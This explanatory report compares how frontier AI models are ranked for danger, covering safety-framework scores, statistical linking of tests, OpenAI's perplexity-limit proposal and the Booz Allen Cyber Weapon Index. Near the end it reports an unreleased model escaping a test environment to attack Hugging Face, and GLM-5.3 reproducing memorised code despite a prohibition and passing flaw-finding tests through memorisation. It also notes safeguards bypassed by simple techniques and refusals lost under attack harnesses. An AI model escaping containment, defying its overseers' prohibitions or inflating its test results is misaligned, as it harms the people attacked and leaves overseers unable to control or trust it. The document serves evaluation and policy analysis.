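The reviewers can also judge how firm a commitment is, which METR's counts can't show. METR listed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the companies with conditions for halting development. Seven months later, the Future of Life Institute reported that all three had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own when a model approached a red line.

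*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, covers only the written policies. The researchers scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best company on every criterion. That score is 54%, three times the median. Companies therefore seem able to improve their scores, because at least one company has already adopted each of the practices needed.

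| Dimension | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

A company that copied its best competitors would still have large gaps, especially in risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. This is one reason the companies' thresholds are so hard to align.

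Readers can learn little about any model from these scores. Anthropic scored 75% for documenting an executive risk officer, while the median company scored zero. Another company could match Anthropic's score by creating the same post, without changing what its models can do. The researchers also caution that a company's written commitments may not reflect what it does, and that they checked whether commitments were present, not how good they were.

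The two assessments also aren't fully independent, because the institute's four indicators for safety frameworks have the same names as SaferAI's four dimensions. Anthropic's lead in both is therefore weaker confirmation than two independent results would be.

### Linking test scores statistically

CAISI's capability scale is based on item response theory. In a common form of the theory, the chance that a model succeeds is:

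P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the test's difficulty, and a is how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. When a is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and a model two units above succeeds 88% of the time.

Suppose one developer gives Test 1 to model A and another gives Test 2 to model B. Both models score 73%. These results don't show which model is better, because one test may be harder. But if an older model, C, has taken both tests, its scores can help show which test is harder, and so how A compares with B.

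| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 50% | 27% | 0 |
| A | 73% | Not taken (predicted 50%) | 1 |
| B | Not taken (predicted 88%) | 73% | 2 |

The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so we can set C's ability at 0. C scored 50% on Test 1, so that test has a difficulty of 0. C scored 27% on Test 2, which gives that test a difficulty of 1. Model A is one unit above Test 1, so its ability is 1. Model B is one unit above Test 2, so its ability is 2. B is therefore the more capable model, although A and B had the same score and never took the same test.

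Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many general benchmarks into a single scale in this way. Anthropic uses its own version, which includes internal tests, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online summary. The method can estimate a model's score from any subset of the tests, whereas an ordinary average would favour a model that had taken only easy ones.

The estimates still have sizeable margins of error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of about 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. A lead of two or three points over it would not, on its own, be convincing evidence that another model is more capable.

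Comparing two models' ranges can also be misleading. If Epoch AI overestimated the difficulty of a test that both models took, both scores would be too high, but the gap between them might be accurate. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer method that gives better-justified margins and allows direct comparisons between models.

### Could the same method link dangerous capability tests?

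CAISI has partly done this in cybersecurity, where it used ExploitBench to place Kimi K3 on its scale. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) tried a looser link. It used release dates to predict models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, then used those ratings to predict scores on three benchmarks, including the hacking test Cybench. It made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation.

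If this link were reliable, a tracker could estimate a missing hacking score from a model's general rating. But the estimate would be too low for a model that had improved mainly at hacking, as GPT-5.3-Codex may have. Linking dangerous capability tests directly to one another would avoid this problem, but it depends on several assumptions.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| One underlying ability explains the scores | A model is good at writing exploits but poor at evading detection |
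| A test is equally difficult for models of equal ability | One model refuses some questions, or has seen the answers in training |
| The bridge models did equally well under both developers' conditions | One developer gave them a much smaller token budget |
| Scores are not at the minimum or maximum | A model solves every task, or none |

The result depends heavily on the assumption about bridge models. In the example above, suppose model C scored only 27% on Test 2 because it ran out of tokens, and would have scored 50% with a larger budget. Test 2 would then be no harder than Test 1, and models A and B would be equally capable, so B's entire lead would have come from the token limit on C's run.

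The formula gives a score below 100% for any finite ability, so GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench sets a lower bound on its ability but no upper bound. To place Astra more precisely, a tracker would need results from a harder test.

The assumption of a single ability is least plausible across domains. A model can get better at breaking into computers without learning any virology, so biology and cyber would need separate scales. Even within biology, whether Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol ranks higher depends on the test.

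Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would be good for linking the developers' tests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could each run the same few open models, with refusals removed, on their private tests and publish the scores. They wouldn't need a rival's permission or have to reveal their questions. But the models must be neither too strong nor too weak for the tests. Kimi K3, for instance, never took full control of a program in ExploitBench, so that measure is little use for judging its ability.

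The resulting scale would rank models by their test scores, but it would not show where High or a CCL lies. Human experts could take the same tests to provide reference points, but someone would still have to decide how high a model must score before the model gives an attacker a dangerous amount of help.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't require dangerous capability tests. In *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

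Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity as the shared measure, which they call OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". They want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they don't specify where that limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen if a company broke the rules.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and lower is better. If a model consistently gives the correct next token a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2. If the probability is 25%, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. They measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text before any reinforcement learning.

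OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure a week earlier and published the company's figures. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that log-perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. Pachocki argues that transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below that level.

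The measure needs no grader, and it has kept registering progress while many benchmarks have become too easy. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

However, two companies' figures aren't comparable unless they use the same text and the same units. OpenAI uses text from its own codebase, which other companies can't use to test their models. Models also divide text into tokens differently, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

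Suppose two models predict a passage of 1,000 characters equally well, with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 200 tokens and the other into 250, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.8, so the second looks better. The loss per character is 0.2 for both. An outside body could make companies' results comparable by testing all their models on the same secret collection of text and reporting the loss per character.

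Mowshowitz thinks the figures would be useful even without this, because the trend within each company matters most at first. That trend may be enough for a company to pace its own work, but it doesn't help readers compare one company's model with another's.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

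The first is that loss doesn't register what a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
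| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

OpenAI's biology ratings support Kaplan's objection. By Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph, pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Yet during that period OpenAI began treating its models as High capability in biology. A limit based on perplexity could have missed the change that led OpenAI to strengthen its biological safeguards.

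The measure fits OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings better. Cotra and colleagues date the faster fall in loss to February 2026, the month OpenAI released its first model rated High in cybersecurity. Astra reached Critical seven months later. But reinforcement learning may also have improved over these months, so the timing doesn't show that better pretraining caused the new abilities.

Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily game the measure. A company could avoid the limit and give up almost nothing by changing its training so that the reported loss got worse while the model stayed just as capable, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report. For example, it might exclude text similar to the test text from pretraining and teach the model the same skills later. An outside body could measure the loss accurately and still not detect this,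 because the loss really would be worse.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents. A limit could therefore leave companies with models that were equally capable but harder to trust.

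Training compute isn't a good substitute for a common scale. Most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Faisal reports that this was far below outside estimates, so a ranking based on those estimates would have used the wrong numbers.

Kaplan wants companies to track three things besides loss: how capable a model is after all its training, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors working inside the companies would check the results. A score such as the Epoch Capabilities Index could cover general capability, including gains from reinforcement learning. But it would combine many skills into one number, so two models with the same score could differ greatly in how much they help someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network.

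## What do public rankings of the most dangerous model rest on?

Public rankings of the most dangerous model rest mostly on hacking tests. These tests show which models are best at finding software flaws or breaking into networks under one set of conditions. The rankings usually leave out how well a model's safeguards work and who can use the model, and they can't cover models outsiders can't access.

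### What "dangerous" can mean

How dangerous a model is depends on what it can do, what it tends to do on its own, how well its safeguards hold, who can use it, and whether its weights are public. Public weights matter even if everyone can already use the model, because anyone who downloads them can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't take them back.

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but they differ on two of these points:

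| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| What it can do | Same | Same |
| What it tends to do | Probably similar | Probably similar |
| Safeguards | Strict in cybersecurity and biology | Looser in both |
| Who can use it | The general public | Vetted organisations |
| Weights | Private | Private |

Anthropic began selling its Mythos-class models this way in June 2026, when it announced Fable 5 for the general public with some high-risk requests blocked. Axios described this "selective access" as a strategy the leading developers were converging on.

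A ranking by capability should put Fable and Mythos in the same place. A ranking by how much help one malicious user could get would put Mythos higher. But if the number of malicious users also counts, Fable could rank higher. Suppose 10,000 people try to misuse Fable and its safeguards fail for one in 1,000 of them, so ten people get the model's full help. If five of Mythos's vetted users had bad intentions, Mythos would help fewer attackers even if nothing stopped any of them.

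### The Booz Allen Cyber Weapon Index

The US defence contractor Booz Allen published its Cyber Weapon Index on 2 September 2026. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) ranks nine American and nine Chinese models. Each model controlled an attacker's computer without human help or added software. A model's score is the average of two parts, each scored out of 100.

The first part tests whether the model can find flaws in compiled software without seeing the source code. It uses a small program with a planted flaw and a large library in real use with a previously unknown flaw.

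The second part measures how far the model gets in an attack on a company network that runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. The attack has seven stages, from scouting the network to taking full administrative control. Each model attempts it both with and without a stolen employee login. Booz Allen scores the attacks from network traffic and security logs, so a model's false reports of success don't count.

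| Rank | Model | Finding flaws | Carrying out attacks | Index | Furthest stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Mythos | 74 | 86 | 80 | Full control |
| 2 | Grok-4.5 | 43 | 55 | 49 | Full control |
| 3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 39 | 53 | 46 | Moving between machines |
| 4 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 20 | 56 | 38 | Full control |
| 5 | Kimi K3 | 38 | 38 | 38 | Moving between machines |
| 6 | GLM-5.2 | 27 | 47 | 37 | Full control |
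| 7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 22 | 50 | 36 | Obtaining logins |
| 15 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 27 | 13 | Initial access |

Mythos scored highest on both parts of the index, finding flaws and carrying out attacks, so it would rank first however much each part counted. Ranks in the middle of the table depend more on the weights. Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark tie because the two parts count equally. Muse Spark would lead by 41.6 to 38 if carrying out attacks counted for 60%, and Kimi K3 would lead by 38 to 34.4 if finding flaws did.

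The last column can be misleading because four models took full control at least once, but Booz Allen concluded that only Mythos could carry out the whole attack. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, interprets the charts to mean that a model had to succeed reliably to qualify. Only Mythos succeeded on the harder version, which didn't provide a stolen login.

The scores for finding flaws come from only two programs. Booz Allen says models of every kind did almost perfectly on the planted flaw, yet eight of the 18 have an overall score of 0 for finding flaws. It also says that all nine leading models it tested on the genuine flaw scored zero, but then that Anthropic's best models identified the flaw and Mythos could exploit it. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* points out that the report doesn't reconcile these statements.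 Even if Mythos did exploit the flaw, one success in one library is limited evidence that it is better at finding flaws in general.

The attack tests are more realistic. Sanabria considers a Microsoft network a reasonable choice because many victims of real attacks have one. But he criticises Booz Allen for not publishing the cost of the attacks, because that cost could deter criminals. He also assumes that no defenders were trying to stop the models. Booz Allen calls the network "defended" and mentions intrusion-detection sensors, but a sensor can record an attack without blocking it.

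### How updates, refusals and added software changed the ranking

Booz Allen's first ranking omitted GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI had declared the model Critical in cybersecurity the day before. A week later, Booz Allen reissued the report with an addendum that superseded the original rankings where noted. By Sanabria's reading, Astra joined Mythos in completing the attack reliably, while three other models did so occasionally.

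On 28 October, Booz Allen (2026) expanded the index to 30 models and ranked Claude Opus 5 first. Opus 5 took full control in every attempt, with and without a stolen login, and got the highest score yet for finding flaws. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller Chinese model that people can run on their own computers, entered at number seven. It scored 70 for carrying out attacks, compared with a previous Chinese high of 47 and an American high of 86.

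Refusals now affect the results. The original 18 models included none from Google, but the October update included Gemini 3.8. Both it and Grok 4.7 refused to carry out attacks when Booz Allen lacked special access from the provider. If a refused attack scores zero, a model that refuses every attack can score at most 50 on the index, even with a perfect score for finding flaws. Its rank would then depend partly on what kind of account Booz Allen had.

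A bigger problem is that a model's performance can depend on the harness. When Booz Allen connected Claude Sonnet to hacking tools through an attack harness, Sonnet rivalled Mythos. The Next Web identifies the model as Sonnet 5, which had ranked 15th, 67 points behind. Some of the improvement may have come from fewer refusals, since Booz Allen also found that a model may refuse an attack in one set-up and carry it out in another.

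A ranking of models without harnesses compares what the models can do alone. Real attackers can add harnesses, though, and Booz Allen hasn't tested how much these would help the Chinese or open-weight models. The experiment suggests that a model near the bottom of the table could be almost as useful to a well-equipped attacker as the one at the top.

Booz Allen also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells cyber services. Booz Allen (2026) announced both the index and Vellox Labs Guile, a product for defending against autonomous AI attacks. This is a reason to be cautious about the firm's forecast that most of the models would match Mythos within six months, since a growing threat helps sell defences, but it is little reason to think the firm favoured one model over another.

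### Can one number combine capability and safeguards?

Another index, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis (2026), combines three tests of how well AI agents find and fix vulnerabilities. Finding a vulnerability can help an attacker, but fixing one mainly helps a defender, so the top model could be the most useful rather than the most dangerous.

Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, monitors models from 15 developers. In its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on its tests of safeguards, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. Concordia AI also uses scores on MASK, a test of honesty, as an early sign of whether people might lose control of a model. Only four models scored above 80, and 30% scored below 50.

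These scores are too old to describe the current models, but they show how much a ranking depends on what it measures. Anthropic's models look the most dangerous on the Cyber Weapon Index and among the safest on Concordia AI's tests of safeguards, and both results could be right.

An index could combine capability and safeguards in one number, but someone would have to decide how much each counts. Suppose three invented models have scores from 0 to 100 for capability and for how weak their safeguards are:

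| Model | Capability | Weakness of safeguards | Both count equally | Capability counts for 75% | Multiplied, then divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | 55 | 72.5 | 18 |
| B | 60 | 70 | 65 | 62.5 | 42 |
| C | 10 | 100 | 55 | 32.5 | 10 |

Model B ranks as the most dangerous if both scores count equally, but model A does if capability counts for 75% of the total. The two models swap places at 62.5%, and no test can establish whether capability should count for more or less than that.

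Another flaw of averaging is that counting each score equally rates model C as dangerous as A, although C can do very little harm. Multiplying the scores avoids this, because weak safeguards then matter only if the model is capable. But a very capable model with perfect safeguards would score zero, even though someone could steal its weights or it could cause harm on its own. Such an index is useful only if its publisher also releases the separate scores, so that readers can apply their own priorities.

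### Is GLM-5.3 in the same class as Mythos?

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (29 September 2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported for Anthropic that the model resembled Claude Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete exploits by itself. They also found that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards.

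The capability scores are close, but only between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports 50 successful exploits in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for Mythos Preview. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by at least six successes more than half the time.

Later Mythos models are much better. Claude Mythos 5.1 took full control in 222 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, more than four times GLM-5.3's success rate if Anthropic used the same test and scoring for both. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, correctly attributes the claim to Anthropic, but "Mythos-class" doesn't specify which Mythos model Anthropic used for comparison.

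Broader tests also put GLM-5.3 behind the leading closed models. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that it was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, at the level the closed models had reached six or seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so the closed models reached that level in January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 may therefore be unusually good at writing exploits compared with its other hacking skills.

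The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten long attacks in Irregular's tests, though the two sets of scenarios may differ in difficulty.

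Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of GLM-5.3's successes. In a separate test, the model had to find flaws that Irregular had added to open-source code. Code memorised from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot what has changed without being good at finding flaws. In another test, Irregular prohibited the model from reproducing memorised code, but it repeatedly did so. This is evidence about the model's tendencies, which the hacking indices don't measure.

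Anthropic has an interest in the dispute, because it competes with Z.ai and evidence that open weights are dangerous supports its decision to keep its own weights private. But other organisations agree with Anthropic about much of GLM-5.3's capability. According to Fasano and colleagues, the US government's CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its 17 September assessment.

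Z.ai had issued its own warning on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Its co-founder Tang Jie also presented the model as "ready for cyber defense", according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. Anthropic and Z.ai therefore seem to agree that the model is good at hacking, and differ more on whether releasing it was safe.

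The writer Nathan Lambert replied to the warnings on 6 October. Blanco reports that, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out, Lambert found no serious attack publicly attributed to it and thought this weakened the case for banning open models. This is some evidence against an immediate wave of attacks. But a month is a short time, and investigators may not know which model was responsible, because an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no records with a provider. A rise in attacks above earlier trends soon after the release of capable open models would be better evidence of harm than attributed cases alone.

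Saxe had already argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that availability matters more than peak ability. Criminals can run GLM-5.2 privately, without safeguards, and use it for many parts of their work. On the original Cyber Weapon Index, GLM-5.2 scored 37 and Mythos scored 80. But Mythos adds nothing to the threat from an attacker who can't get access to it, so GLM-5.2 is the more dangerous model in that case. The argument is weaker for a state that might steal Mythos's weights or gain access through a vetted organisation.

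### Does "first Critical model" mean "most dangerous model"?

When OpenAI described Astra as its first Critical model, it was comparing Astra with OpenAI's own threshold, not with Claude or Gemini. The description therefore doesn't show that Astra is the most dangerous model.

In Booz Allen's tests for the Cyber Weapon Index, Astra and Mythos could both complete the network attack reliably, although only Astra had a Critical label. By late October, the top model was Opus 5, which also lacks the label. A model without the label can therefore match or beat a labelled one on a test of real attacks. This doesn't prove that Mythos or Opus 5 meets OpenAI's definition of Critical, because Booz Allen's network may be easier to attack than the hardened systems in that definition.

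"Most dangerous" is also a claim about every kind of severe harm. The Cyber Weapon Index doesn't test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and neither does Astra's cybersecurity rating. Either one could support a headline saying that a model is among the most capable at hacking, but calling it the most dangerous model overall would require much more evidence.

### Models that public rankings leave out

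Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5. A few weeks later, Booz Allen published its index with Mythos at the top. The unreleased model might have scored higher. Greater general capability doesn't guarantee better hacking, but readers couldn't tell from the public ranking whether the unreleased model was better at it.

An unreleased model is less dangerous in one respect, because outsiders can't misuse a model they can't access. But an employee could misuse it, a thief could copy its weights, or the model could cause harm on its own. The attack on Hugging Face, which involved an unreleased OpenAI model, shows that this last risk is real. Booz Allen reports that AI found new vulnerabilities and escaped a test environment to carry out the attack.

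Rankings can also miss the newest public models. Booz Allen's October update came before Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. For unreleased models, evaluators working inside the companies could run the same tests and publish only whether any internal model beat the public leader. Readers would then know whether the top-ranked model was the most capable one, and companies would reveal less about their unreleased products than if they published full scores.
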